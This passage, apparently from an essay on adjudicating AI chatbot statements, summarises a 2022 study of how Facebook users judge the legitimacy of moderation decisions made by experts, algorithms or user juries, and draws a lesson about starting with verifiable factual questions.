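*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) suggests how this could happen. The researchers showed 100 American Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of other users, but their view of a decision's legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. The sample was small and the posts were not chatbot answers. Still, if people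 judge an adjudicator of AI statements the same way, it would keep more of their trust by starting with questions like the Arizona deadline, where voters of both parties can look up the statute and see that the ruling is correct.
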